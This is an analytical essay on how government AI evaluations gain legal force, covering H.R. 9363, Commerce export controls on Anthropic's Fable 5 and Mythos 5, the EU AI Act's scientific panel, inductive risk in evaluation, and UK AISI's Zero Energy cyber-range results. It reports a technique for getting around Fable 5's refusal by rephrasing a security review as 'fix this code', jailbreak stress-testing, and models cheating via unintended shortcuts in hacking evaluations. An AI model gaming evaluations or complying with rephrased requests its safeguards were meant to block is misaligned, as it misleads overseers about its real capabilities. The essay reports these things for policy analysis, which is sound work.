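| Indicators shared under the 2015 act | No suit over the sharing itself | Allowed for rules on cyber threats | Barred for lawful activities |
| Company information under H.R. 9363 | Not barred, but confidential | Doubtful if the rule covers the supplier | Barred |

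### Would the ban cover the centre's own test results?

Suppose a developer lends the centre an unreleased model, and the centre finds that the model completes a simulated attack in 8 of 10 runs. The ban covers information "shared with or provided to" the director by a company. The most natural reading is that it doesn't cover this result, because the centre produced it.

Other drafters have expressly covered information derived from a report. The FAA's rule on pilots' reports does so, as does a draft amendment submitted to the House Rules Committee (2026) on companies' submissions to the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission. The amendment covers information "derived from" a submission if that information would reveal the submission's substance. H.R. 9363 has no equivalent wording.

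A developer could reply that a model is itself information, and that testing an unreleased model reveals what the developer shared in confidence. This argument is stronger for a report that describes how the safeguards work than for one that gives only a score. A court might let a regulator use the score, such as 8 of 10 attacks succeeding, but not the developer's explanation of why they succeeded. The regulator would then lack some of the information it needed to interpret the score.

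The ban would matter much less for Chinese open-weight models. CAISI ran GLM-5.2 on its own servers, as anyone who downloads the model can, so a regulator could use everything in that assessment. The bill would mostly protect developers that cooperate with the centre, and the leading ones are American.

### Publication and the White House

Under the bill, the director "may" publish the centre's evaluations. This is an improvement on 2026, when White House officials could tell CAISI to stop publishing and no statute gave the decision to anyone else. But the commerce secretary would appoint the director through a deputy, and the bill doesn't protect a director who publishes something the secretary dislikes. The permission to publish also refers only to the paragraph on evaluations, and the voluntary agreements are in a different paragraph, so it is unclear whether the director could publish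 results from tests under those agreements without the developer's consent.

The White House would have to include the director in any interagency process it convenes on AI policy. The director could also send assessments and recommendations straight to the National Security Council and the White House science office. CAISI's results seemed to have little effect on the export controls for Mythos and Fable, and this access would help with that problem. It would also give the centre a part in making policy, through advice the public might never see. Officials at those meetings could hear things from a developer that the use ban would then stop them from acting on through regulation, and the bill makes no exception for emergencies.

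The whole section of law would expire five years after enactment. The 2015 act keeps protecting information that companies shared before it expires, but H.R. 9363 has no such provision. A document that a developer shared in the fourth year might therefore no longer be protected in the sixth.

### Access or a shield?

The case for the ban is that the centre depends on developers' goodwill. A developer can let it test a model while withholding the internal documents that would show testers where to look, and a promise that no regulator will use those documents might persuade the developer to share them. The export controls on Mythos and Fable came days after CAISI had apparently tested the two models. Even if the tests had little to do with the decision, other developers may have noticed the timing. A small centre also relies more on what companies tell it. The bill authorises $20 million a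 year and lets the centre hire at most 15 experts under special pay rules. Its sponsor, Representative Jay Obernolte, called the funding "insufficient" but withdrew two amendments, one to raise it to $100 million a year and one to remove the cap on experts, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026).

Developers already let CAISI test their models without a ban on regulatory use of the results, so a ban could only add to existing access. NASA's experience suggests that people report more when they don't fear punishment, but the FAA can still use what it learns from the reports to fix the system for everyone. H.R. 9363 would restrict that use as well, and it is hard to see why a developer would need so much protection to cooperate.

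The ban could also protect a developer from regulation based on other evidence. If a regulator acted on a weakness that the developer had disclosed to the centre, the developer could claim that the regulator had used the disclosure. American prosecutors who charge a witness who testified under immunity face a similar problem, and they must prove that their evidence came from an independent source. H.R. 9363 doesn't specify who would have to prove what. A cautious regulator might avoid the centre and repeat its tests, much as OSHA came to duplicate NIOSH's work.

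Obernolte doesn't seem to think voluntary arrangements are enough. ExecutiveGov's *Bipartisan Lawmakers Press House Leaders on AI Risks* reports that in September 2026 he and nine other House members signed a letter calling voluntary self-reporting by the industry insufficient. He has also backed a separate bill that would put duties on frontier developers. If both bills became law as drafted, a regulator could have the power to act on a danger but not the right to use what the developer had told the centre about it.

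The House Science Committee approved H.R. 9363 by 29 votes to none on 25 June. It added three amendments, on standards for AI agents, research into explaining how models work, and trends in AI systems that do AI research. As the committee describes them, none concerns the use ban. The committee's *H.R. 9363, AI Security and Innovation Act* lists the Information Technology Industry Council, a trade body for technology companies, among the bill's endorsers. The American Institute of Physics' tracker, *AI Security and Innovation Act of 2026* (2026), lists no action after the committee vote.

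In September Obernolte suggested combining the bill with others for a House vote in December, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026). If Congress doesn't pass the bill before the new Congress begins in January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it. Democrats will control both chambers in the new Congress, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026).

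## Which AI assessments already have legal consequences?

Government assessments of AI models already affect what companies can release, even though Congress hasn't passed H.R. 9363. In the United States, these assessments take effect through an executive order, export controls and purchasing decisions, and officials have published few of their reasons. European Union law, by contrast, sets out what can follow from a scientific panel's warning and who decides.

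### A voluntary scheme with a secret threshold

Section 3 of Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on 2 June 2026, requires several agencies to develop classified tests of AI models' hacking abilities and decide how much ability makes a model a "covered frontier model" (*Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, Federal Register, 2026). The director of the National Security Agency makes "such a determination" after consulting other officials. That phrase might refer only to setting the threshold, but National Law Review's *Balancing Innovation and Risk* interprets it to include designating particular models.

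Designation directly affects only a developer that has joined a voluntary scheme. The developer can give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners". The developer and the government together choose those partners, which might include banks or power companies. An earlier draft set the period at 90 days, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*.

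The agencies met their 1 August deadline for designing the framework, but the White House wouldn't disclose what it contained, who had seen it or when companies would use it, Constantin (2026) reported in *The White House says its AI framework is done*. The framework was still unpublished on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. It remained unpublished on 13 October, when Conner (2026) asked in *The Many Open Questions* which models it covers and whether it stops developers from sharing models with foreign governments. The second question matters to UK AISI because it can test an American model before release only if the developer provides it.

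The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, so no outsider can catch a mistake. It proposes that federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, act as independent assessors and leave the final decision to the agencies. These centres don't depend on AI companies for money, but several depend on the Defense Department, which includes the NSA. Those centres would be more independent of the developers than of the NSA director, whose work they would be checking.

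The government has good reason to keep the test tasks secret, but it could still describe in general terms what a covered model can do, such as break into a defended company network without human help.

The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points to other gaps. Developers can decline to take part, the criteria may cover too few models, and 30 days may be too short to find the risks. Companies that do join could face more probing questions about their training data and their own safety tests.

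A designation could also gain legal force that the order doesn't give it. OSHA once required labelling for substances on the health department's list of carcinogens, and a regulator with suitable powers could likewise impose a duty on developers of models on the NSA's list of covered models. A developer would then have to comply because of a classified test it might never see in full.

Section 3(c) of the order seems meant to reassure developers about this. It provides that "nothing in this section shall be construed to authorize" a mandatory licence or clearance for new AI models, and National Law Review called the provision an "explicit prohibition" on such requirements. Ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department told Anthropic it needed a licence.

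### The letter to Anthropic

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which share an underlying model, on 9 June. Fable 5 was available to the public and had strong safeguards, including classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that detect and block requests for help with hacking. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and only a small group of trusted organisations could use it, for defensive work.

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's letter arrived at 5:21pm on Friday 12 June. It required Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreign national access to either model, anywhere in the world, including its own foreign employees in the United States. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to The Straits Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models*. Anthropic couldn't reliably check its users' nationality immediately, so it switched off both models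 for everyone.

Mondaq's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls To Advanced AI Models* examines the two legal grounds Lutnick cited. One is a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other is a regulation that lets the Commerce Department require a licence when there is an "unacceptable risk" that an item will end up with the military intelligence services of certain countries, including China and Russia.

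Both grounds relied on strained readings of the rules. The department had never before treated an AI model itself as a controlled technology. It had also advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that letting someone use software remotely isn't an export if they don't receive the software's code or technology. A bill pending in Congress would give it power over remote access. The military intelligence rule covers named countries, but the letter covered every foreigner, including Canadians and Britons.

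"Unacceptable risk", like "unreasonable risk" in chemical law, is a legal predicate that requires both an estimate of the risk and a judgement that it is unacceptable. Lutnick gave no factual basis for either. According to Mondaq, the models' reported hacking abilities provide some factual support for a risk involving foreign intelligence services. That seems right, but Mondaq found no precedent for a worldwide restriction on those grounds.

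The letter contained no facts, so outsiders had to piece together the reasons from leaks. *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent* (Hoefer, 2026) lists several possible reasons, including a fear that a group linked to China had gained access to Mythos. That claim came from a single source, and Anthropic said officials had never raised it.

### What the government was worried about

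The better-documented reason is a report by researchers at Amazon, who had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic asked Katie Moussouris, founder of the security company Luta Security, to assess the report. According to her account, which thezvi quotes in *The Once And Future Fable #3*, the researchers used open-source code with publicly known flaws and new code in which they had planted flaws. Fable 5 refused to review the code for security problems. The researchers then asked it to "fix this code" and, in several manual steps, turned its answers into scripts for testing the repairs.

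Moussouris concluded that this was ordinary defensive work, not a way around the safeguards, according to The Record's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s frontier cybersecurity AI models*. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes tests in which several less capable models found the same flaws. In one case Fable 5 had also written code showing how to exploit a flaw, and every other model Anthropic tried, including its small Haiku 4.5, could do the same.

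The government's account is very different. Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* reports that officials thought the technique gave access to Mythos's full hacking abilities. A senior official blamed the company's "recklessness" in responding to the problem. Sources said the government had told Anthropic this release would be the first test of the new executive order, and that the company dismissed the government's concerns. A source close to Anthropic said officials gave no details when they first called and asked the company to withdraw Fable 5 within 90 minutes, and that the company never refused to fix anything.

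Officials also complained that Anthropic had ignored the executive order by not waiting for a planned clearinghouse, according to The Decoder's *The US government may be asking Anthropic the impossible*. This complaint is weak. Under the order, the clearinghouse coordinates the repair of software flaws and is given no role in approving models. The government had until early July to set it up and until August to design the early-access scheme, and Anthropic could not have used either on 9 June.

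The technical disagreement matters more. Anthropic had an obvious interest in calling the problem minor, and it chose Moussouris, but its claim is specific enough for the government to test. More than 100 security professionals also signed an open letter opposing the controls. But the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #75* points out that Anthropic had judged Mythos 5 too dangerous to release publicly. If users could easily get around the safeguards, Fable 5 would be dangerous too. A good assessment would therefore have measured how much more a user could do with the technique than with models already on sale. If the government made such an assessment before 12 June, it hasn't published it.

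### What CAISI contributed

CAISI was well placed to answer that question because it had apparently tested both models days before the controls. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) also reports that the US government, UK AISI, private testers and Anthropic's own staff spent thousands of hours before the launch trying to defeat Fable 5's safeguards. None of them found a universal jailbreak, which would unlock a wide range of hacking abilities at once.

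After the letter, Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the Amazon technique in more than 99% of cases. It also blocks harmless requests more often during ordinary programming. Anthropic reports that CAISI's researchers tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were "extraordinarily strong".

If that is accurate, the government's testers thought highly of the same safeguards that had worried other officials enough to restrict the model. The two views could both be right, because strong safeguards can have one serious gap. But the public heard CAISI's view only from Anthropic, the party with the most to gain from it. A few days before Lutnick sent his letter, White House officials had told the centre to stop publishing its model assessments.

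The department eased the controls on 26 June. It had evaluated "diversion risks", and Lutnick determined that appropriate safeguards were in place for certain organisations to use Mythos 5, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). He listed those organisations in an annex and reserved the right to change the list "at any time". Anthropic's foreign employees also regained access to Mythos 5. Fable 5, the version with the stronger safeguards, stayed under the original restrictions for four more days. This sequence makes sense if officials worried most about who was using a model, since they knew which organisations were on the list but could not know who would use Fable 5.

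On 30 June Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models. According to Reuters' *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable, Mythos AI models*, he cited Anthropic's agreement to look for and deal with security risks, report malicious activity, and work with the government on protocols and releases for "Mythos, Fable and future models". Cybersecurity News (2026) reports that the department had also updated its evaluation of the diversion risk. The department could still reimpose restrictions, according to DW.

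Lutnick's determination was a regulatory finding with immediate legal effect. But outsiders can't tell how much it depended on CAISI's tests, the new classifier or Anthropic's promises. An adoption step would have required him to explain that. The promises about future models suggest that technical evidence wasn't the only consideration, since they couldn't make Fable 5 safer. Anthropic also offered government testers earlier access to its models, staff to work alongside them and computing power for their research. It had already been cooperating for nearly two years, but it made these offers while the government was deciding whether Anthropic could sell its best product.

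### Why section 3(c) didn't prevent the licence

Section 3(c) only stops officials from reading section 3 of the order as a source of power to license AI models. Lutnick cited the 2018 export control law and its regulations instead. Under section 5, agencies keep whatever authority other laws give them, and the order creates no rights that anyone can enforce against the government. So even if a court had thought the letter contradicted the spirit of section 3(c), Anthropic couldn't have won on that ground.

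Trump could have written a stronger clause that barred agencies from using any of their powers to make developers get a licence before releasing a model, or from using what they learned in voluntary tests for that purpose. But a president can easily revoke such an instruction. Only Congress could have made the restriction last, by amending the export law or by enacting a use limit like the one in H.R. 9363.

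Congress has also made export control decisions hard to challenge in court. Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, sued anyway, arguing among other things that the department had exceeded its legal powers. That argument is stronger than a complaint that the department failed to give reasons, because it concerns what Congress authorised, not how well the department explained itself. In a letter on 18 June, the Office of Rep. Liccardo (2026) called the controls a significant new use of the export law that raised questions for other AI developers.

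On 26 June, the day the government partly relaxed the controls on Mythos 5, OpenAI limited the release of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request. The government calls such cooperation voluntary, and no one had publicly threatened OpenAI, but the company had just seen a competitor lose its best product for two weeks. OpenAI said that it doesn't "believe this kind of government access process should become the long-term default" (Gold, 2026, *White House lifts export control on Anthropic*). Its chief executive, Sam Altman, did not object to extensive safety testing but wrote, "I just don't like the idea of the government picking the customers".

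Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* called the result a licensing regime without a formal testing process or an agreed threshold. That description fits June 2026 fairly well. When Lutnick announced the end of the controls, he wrote that the government had worked to "analyze and approve Fable 5", although the executive order disclaimed any requirement for approval. Not every frontier model has needed a licence since then, because the department withdrew the one formal requirement it had imposed. Hoefer worries that separate enforcement decisions can accumulate until they work like a rule that nobody formally proposed or opened to public comment.

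The critics mostly accept that the government needs some power of this kind. Anthropic wants it to be able to block unsafe releases through a statutory process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". The missing piece in June was an agreed way to decide when a weakness in a model's safeguards is serious enough to act on. Anthropic has since begun drafting one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. It would score a jailbreak on four things:

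- how much it adds to what existing tools can do
- how many different kinds of attack it helps with
- how much work an attacker needs to put in
- how easily an attacker could discover it

The Amazon technique would score close to zero on the first of these if, as Anthropic's evidence indicates, weaker models could do the same work. If it unlocked Mythos's full abilities, as the officials claimed, it would score high on the first two. A shared scale wouldn't have settled which account was true, but both sides would have known what to measure. Someone would still have to decide what score justifies withdrawing a product, and it shouldn't be the companies that sell these models.

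### The European panel

The shutdown also cut off customers in Europe, although no European authority had decided that the models were dangerous. Solicitors Journal's *What Anthropic’s model shutdown means for AI law and contracts* (2026) predicted that the EU would see this as proof that it was right to want to depend less on foreign AI. The EU already had its own law for such cases, the AI Act of 2024, which works very differently from Lutnick's letter.

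The EU AI Act puts extra duties on developers of general-purpose AI models with "systemic risk", roughly those whose abilities or reach could cause serious harm across the EU. They must test these models, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft. The law presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. A developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching that threshold, and can argue that its model is an exception.

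This presumption applies almost automatically, but it depends on a quantity the developer can calculate without waiting for anyone's assessment. Computing power is also a crude measure of danger, because a developer might build a dangerous model with much less of it. The scientific panel is meant to help with such cases.

The panel's experts must be independent of AI developers. The panel can send the Commission a "qualified alert", setting out the facts and its reasons, if it has reason to suspect that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level or meets the conditions for systemic risk. Suppose a small company trains a model with a fifth of the computing power at which the Act presumes systemic risk, and tests suggest that the model can attack company networks as well as the leading models can. The panel could send an alert, and the Commission would then consider the Act's criteria,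 which include the model's size, its benchmark results and how many people and businesses use it. If the Commission designated the model, the company would have to meet the extra duties, and it could ask the Commission to reconsider after six months.

Scientists can honestly meet the "reason to suspect" standard because the panel doesn't have to conclude that a model is unsafe or decide what should happen to it. The panel's alert alone changes nobody's legal duties. The Commission adopts the panel's assessment by designating the model, and the company can challenge that designation in the EU courts.

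An alert about a concrete risk can also lead to an investigation. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce the rules on these models. It can demand documents and test a model, either through the interface that customers use or with access to the source code. It can order a developer to reduce a risk if the Commission's evaluation raises "serious and substantiated concern". It can also restrict a model or take it off the market, and fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

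These powers make the panel less dependent on developers' goodwill, because it can ask the Commission to demand the information it needs. CAISI has no comparable route. EU law also requires the Commission to give reasons for its binding decisions, so a restriction with as little explanation as Lutnick's would be easy to challenge in court. The drawback is that the Commission acts more slowly. Lutnick took two of the most capable models in the world offline in one evening, and the Commission would find it difficult to do that lawfully, even in an emergency that justified it.

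Under the Act, the Commission "may" use its powers after an alert, but it has no deadline for deciding and no duty to explain publicly why it did nothing. The history of OSHA and NIOSH makes this gap worrying. The Commission can also appoint members of the panel to carry out an evaluation on its behalf, so an expert who raised the alert could end up testing whether it was justified. This is a milder version of the problem with the NSA director's role, and the Commission could avoid it by choosing panel members who hadn't worked on the alert.

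### Proposals in Congress

Members of Congress have proposed several ways of giving the American government clearer power to act. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026) compares the FRONTIER Act, the MONITOR Act and the SAFE AI Act. None has become law, but all three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of frontier models and let the government block dangerous ones.

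The two bills differ in what happens if an evaluation is inconclusive. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a developer releases an advanced model, so a model would stay off the market until the regulator is satisfied. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act would let the government block a model but sets no binding federal safety standards. Without an approval requirement, a developer can presumably release a model unless the regulator acts against it.

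Kimi K3 succeeded in one of ten attempts at a simulated attack. A regulator that had to justify blocking the model would struggle to do so with that result alone, while one that had to justify approving it could reasonably ask for more tests first. The evaluators' report would be the same in both cases, but under an approval system any uncertainty in it counts against the developer, who also bears the cost of any delay.

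The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, would connect evaluation to government action even more closely. It would put government evaluators inside AI companies, where they could see problems long before a release. It would also let the government require limits on how fast models' capabilities grow, and make developers liable for unintended harm their models cause to third parties. Evaluators who work in a company every day could come to depend on its staff, as bank examiners sometimes do, and litigants would want their notes as evidence in liability suits. Most of the draft's measures would take effect after 18 months.

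Trahan and Representative Jay Obernolte had earlier released a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act. According to the Center for AI Safety, the draft relies mainly on mandatory independent audits of frontier developers. An audit examines a company and its procedures, so it can show that a developer skipped a test it had promised to run. It is less suited to deciding whether a particular model is too dangerous to release. The draft would also override state laws on how companies develop AI, but not laws on how people use it. The three later bills would leave stronger state laws in place.

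### Purchasing and published promises

Governments can give an assessment force through their purchasing decisions, without regulating anyone. A regulator must usually establish specific legal grounds to take a product off the market, but an agency often needs much less to stop buying it. The effects can spread well beyond the agency. In February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth labelled Anthropic a "supply chain risk" after the two sides failed to agree on how the military could use the company's models. Tom's Hardware reports that the label bars defence contractors from using Anthropic's technology. Anthropic sued to overturn it, and the case was unresolved in June.

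Hegseth's decision followed a dispute over contract terms, so it is poor evidence of how purchasing officials would treat a test result. FedRAMP, the federal programme for approving cloud services, is a more useful model. Outside assessors examine a service's security, and federal officials then decide whether to authorise it. The Federation of American Scientists had this division in mind when it proposed independent assessors for the NSA's tests. A similar programme for AI models could use CAISI's measurements of how easily outsiders can hijack a model, as long as an official explained why a score was good enough for a particular job.

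Some state laws require AI developers to keep their published safety commitments. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), which took effect in January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and to follow it. It also bars them from making materially false or misleading statements about their compliance. The attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million per violation. A similar New York law is due to take effect in January 2027.

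California sets no limit on how dangerous a model may be, so an evaluator's result has no automatic effect there, but it can become important evidence. Suppose a developer's framework promises extra safeguards for any model that can attack a company network without human help. The developer concludes from its own tests that a new model can't do this and releases it without those safeguards. UK AISI then reports that it can. The attorney general could use the report to argue that the developer broke its promise, or that it should have tested more carefully. A court would make the finding on either claim.

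UK AISI's statement that it isn't a regulator wouldn't affect that case, because the legal duty comes from the developer's own words. Developers therefore have a reason to word their frameworks cautiously. A promise to "consider appropriate measures" is much harder to break than one that specifies a test and a score. Developers can also change their frameworks, though the California law requires them to publish any important change within 30 days and give their reasons. An attorney general can enforce whatever a company has promised, however weak, but can't require it to promise more.

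## Can risk be assessed without making policy choices?

An attorney general who uses an evaluator's report to show that a company broke its promise must trust that the evaluator reported facts and left policy to others. Philosophers have argued since the 1950s about whether scientists can separate the two. Stamenkovic (2024) describes a clear shift in recent decades towards the view that values from outside science influence every phase of research. If that view is right, an assessment already contains some policy choices when a regulator receives it, and nobody may have had to defend them.

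### Inductive risk

Rudner (1953) argued in *The Scientist qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* that because evidence never proves a hypothesis completely, a scientist who accepts one must decide that the evidence is strong enough. How strong it needs to be depends on how bad a mistake would be. A chemist testing whether a drug is free of a lethal amount of a toxic ingredient should demand stronger evidence than an inspector checking a batch of belt buckles, for the moral reason that a wrong conclusion about the drug could kill patients, while a wrong conclusion about the buckles would leave some customers with defective belts. Philosophers call the chance of wrongly accepting or rejecting a hypothesis inductive risk.

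Suppose an evaluator puts an AI model through a simulated attack ten times. To keep the arithmetic simple, assume that the model is either "capable", meaning that it succeeds in 30% of runs in the long term, or "weak", meaning that it succeeds in 5%. Before the test the evaluator thinks these equally likely. The model then succeeds once. A capable model would score exactly one in ten about 12.1% of the time, and a weak one about 31.5% of the time, so the probability that this model is capable is now

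12.1 / (12.1 + 31.5) ≈ 28%.

Whether 28% is enough to treat the model as capable depends on the costs of the two possible errors. Let *M* be the cost of missing a capable model, *F* the cost of a false alarm about a weak one, and *p* the probability that the model is capable. Treating it as capable has the lower expected cost when *p* × *M* is greater than (1 − *p*) × *F*, which is the same as

*p* > *F* / (*F* + *M*).

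The threshold is 50% if a miss and a false alarm are equally harmful, and 10% if a miss is nine times as harmful.

| Successes in ten runs | Probability that the model is capable | Errors equally costly | A miss costs nine times as much |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.5% | Treat as weak | Treat as weak |
| 1 | 28% | Treat as weak | Treat as capable |
| 2 | 76% | Treat as capable | Treat as capable |

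Two evaluators could therefore see the same single success, agree on the arithmetic and reach opposite conclusions. If a miss were considered 30 times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold would be about 3%, and even ten failures in a row wouldn't be enough to clear the model, so the evaluator would have to keep testing.

Rudner was mainly concerned with the final decision to accept a hypothesis. In *Inductive Risk and Values in Science* (2000), Heather Douglas found the same problem in earlier steps. One of her examples was research on dioxin, the chemical at issue in the Tozzi case. Pathologists examined slides of liver tissue from rats that had eaten dioxin and had to decide which slides showed cancer. Some slides were borderline, and other pathologists who later examined the same slides got different counts. Calling a borderline slide cancerous risks needless regulation, while calling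 it harmless risks missing a carcinogen. Someone who reads only the final count can't see how the pathologists handled the borderline slides.

AI testers also have to judge borderline results. In July 2026, UK AISI reported that it had found cheating in all of its evaluations of hacking ability. When a model reaches the goal through an unintended shortcut, testers must decide whether to count the run as a success. If they don't, they may underrate a dangerous model, because a real attacker would use the shortcut, but if they do, they may overrate a model that exploited a quirk of the simulation.

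### Leaving the decision to others

The obvious reply to Rudner is that the evaluator can just report 28%. In *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*, Jeffrey (1956) argued that a scientist's job is to assign probabilities to hypotheses, not to accept or reject them. He used the example of a batch of polio vaccine. Testers find no active virus in a sample, which makes it probable to some degree that the whole batch is free of it. Whether that is probable enough depends on whether the vaccine is for children or for pet monkeys, and the hypothesis doesn't specify which.

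Jeffrey's example shows that no single threshold can suit everyone who uses a finding. A public warning about an AI model might be worth issuing at a probability of 10%, because a mistaken warning does little harm, while a ban might require 50% or more. An evaluator who announced only that the model was "capable" would be choosing one threshold for both decisions, and it would probably be wrong for one of them.

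Rudner had anticipated this reply. He argued that a scientist who reports a probability of 28% has accepted the hypothesis that 28% is the right figure, and so has still made a value judgement. This inference seems hasty, because people can be fairly confident of something without settling exactly how confident they are, and an error of a percentage point or two rarely matters.

A better objection is that the figure depends on earlier choices. The evaluator in the example assumed before the test that the model was as likely to be capable as weak. If the evaluator had instead assumed a 10% chance that it was capable, the same result would have given a probability of about 4%, too low even for the warning. Jeffrey acknowledged that many statisticians of his day saw no reasonable way to assign such probabilities in many cases, and he didn't present his own position as fully satisfactory. Reporting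 the raw result, one success in ten, avoids the starting assumption, but that result still depends on the choices that went into the test.

The philosopher Gregor Betz has defended a different way of keeping values out. Scientists can hedge a claim until it is practically certain, for example by writing that they can't rule out that the model is capable. This doesn't require a numerical probability. Betz gave the IPCC as an example. John replied in *The example of the IPCC does not vindicate the Value Free Ideal* that the IPCC still has to translate its findings for the people who use them. The IPCC uses "likely" for a probability of at least 66%. The threshold is public, but somebody had to choose it, and IPCC authors still have to judge whether the evidence for a particular claim meets it.

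Hedging also makes a claim less useful. "The model might be able to attack a company network" is hard to get wrong, but a bank can't do much with it. CAISI's judgement that GLM-5.2 was "probably" the most capable open-weight model is more useful, partly because it could turn out to be false. An adviser has to decide how much certainty to give up to be useful. In *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments*, Steele accepts that critics found real faults in Rudner's argument but defends his conclusion for advisers, who for practical reasons can't avoid value judgements when they communicate with policymakers.

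Jeffrey's reply works well for the last step, the decision to act, which is usually the most political, but badly for the steps that produced the number. It is still useful, because the value-free ideal doesn't have to be all or nothing. Dressel's *Inductive risk* defines the ideal as a rule that scientists should avoid significant value judgements of this kind "as much as possible" when making scientific choices. An evaluator can follow that rule without producing an assessment free of values.

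### The science charade

Assessors and officials also have reasons to hide the value judgements that remain. In *The Science Charade in Toxic Risk Regulation* (1995), the law professor Wendy Wagner argued that American agencies exaggerated the role of science in setting limits on toxic chemicals, and so avoided responsibility for the underlying policy decisions.

Regulators of toxic chemicals often have to settle questions that science can't answer. Researchers can give rats large doses of a chemical and count the tumours, but people usually encounter much smaller doses, and detecting a tiny risk at those doses would take an impossible number of animals. The agency therefore has to make an assumption about how the risk falls as the dose falls. A cautious assumption protects more people and costs industry more. Wagner complained that agencies made this choice and then presented the resulting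 limit as a scientific result.

Agencies gain in at least two ways from presenting policy choices as science. Judges are reluctant to second-guess technical reasoning, so a limit that appears to come from toxicology is more likely to survive in court than one openly based on a preference for caution. Officials also avoid blame, because they can tell angry companies or worried parents that they had no choice given the science. The Red Book committee wanted agencies to write down their usual assumptions in guidelines, which makes this pretense harder to maintain, but an agency can follow its guidelines and still describe the result as pure science.

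Frontier AI makes a slightly different charade possible, in which evaluators and politicians can each deny responsibility for the same decision. An evaluator may insist that it only reports facts, even though its choice of test largely determined how alarming those facts look. A minister may then claim to be only following the evaluator.

Even a summary of results involves policy choices. In December 2025 the British government announced UK AISI's first *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which it described as "not intended to make policy recommendations". The Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* states that the time testers needed to find a general way around a model's safeguards had risen about 40-fold between model generations, and that testers had got around the safeguards of every system they tried.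 A minister could quote the first finding to argue for leaving developers alone, or the second to argue for regulating them. The department included both, which is fairer than many summaries, but it called the progress "huge strides".

### What UK AISI measured in December 2026

On 1 December 2026 UK AISI published results from testing AI models on Zero Energy, its hardest simulated company network so far. The network belongs to a fictional firm that does sensitive commercial research. UK AISI spent five months building it with the security company SpecterOps, and the National Cyber Security Centre, the government's authority on cyber defence, reviewed the design. Earlier simulations contained a weak path for models to find, but nobody planted one in Zero Energy. Each model had to take control of the firm's research systems without human help.

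In *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, Constantin (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs. Its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, succeeded in all 11 runs it completed, and an infrastructure fault cut another short. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra.

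If each run is an independent trial, 12 successes out of 12 rule out a long-run success rate below about 78% at the usual 95% confidence level, or below about 68% at the 99% level. Choosing between these levels is a small case of Rudner's problem, since Rudner pointed out that such levels are only conventions. The choice hardly matters here because the model does very well on either figure.

These success rates apply only to the conditions of the test. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) warns that the results don't show what the public versions would do, because the models ran with their safeguards against hacking switched off. OpenAI reports that in its own tests of attempts to get around those safeguards, Astra refuses 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

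Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI’s hardened cyber range* (2026) lists further limits. The network had automated protection, but no people or AI systems were responding to the attack. It was small, had no real users and didn't depend on cloud services, which most companies now rely on. UK AISI had turned off one group of Windows security features because they didn't work well in the simulation, and the systems lacked the most recent security updates.

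The testers also made an error in setting up the network, which gave the models more access to its internal systems at the start than UK AISI had intended, though the models still had no login details. According to Mathur, in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*, the institute described this as "assumed compromise", as if an attacker had already got partway in. The institute plans to correct the error and test models from both outside and inside the network.

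### From the result to a "Critical" rating

Besides reporting successes, UK AISI judged what the measurements mean. It wrote that the results support OpenAI's view that both models reach "Critical", the threshold in OpenAI's own safety framework for the most dangerous hacking ability.

OpenAI defines two ways for a model to reach the threshold. The first is to find unknown flaws in many well-protected, real-world critical systems and turn them into working attacks without human help. The second is to devise and carry out new attack strategies from start to finish against hardened targets, given only a broad goal. Zero Energy is mostly evidence about the second.

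The description fits in some respects. The models received an objective, though a narrow one, and no instructions on how to reach it. They formed and tested hypotheses and built their own tools, which UK AISI hadn't seen in its earlier simulations, so it had reason to call their behaviour new. "From start to finish" is harder to defend, because the setup error let the models skip part of the job. Whether the network counts as a "hardened target" depends on how much weight one gives to the absence of defenders.

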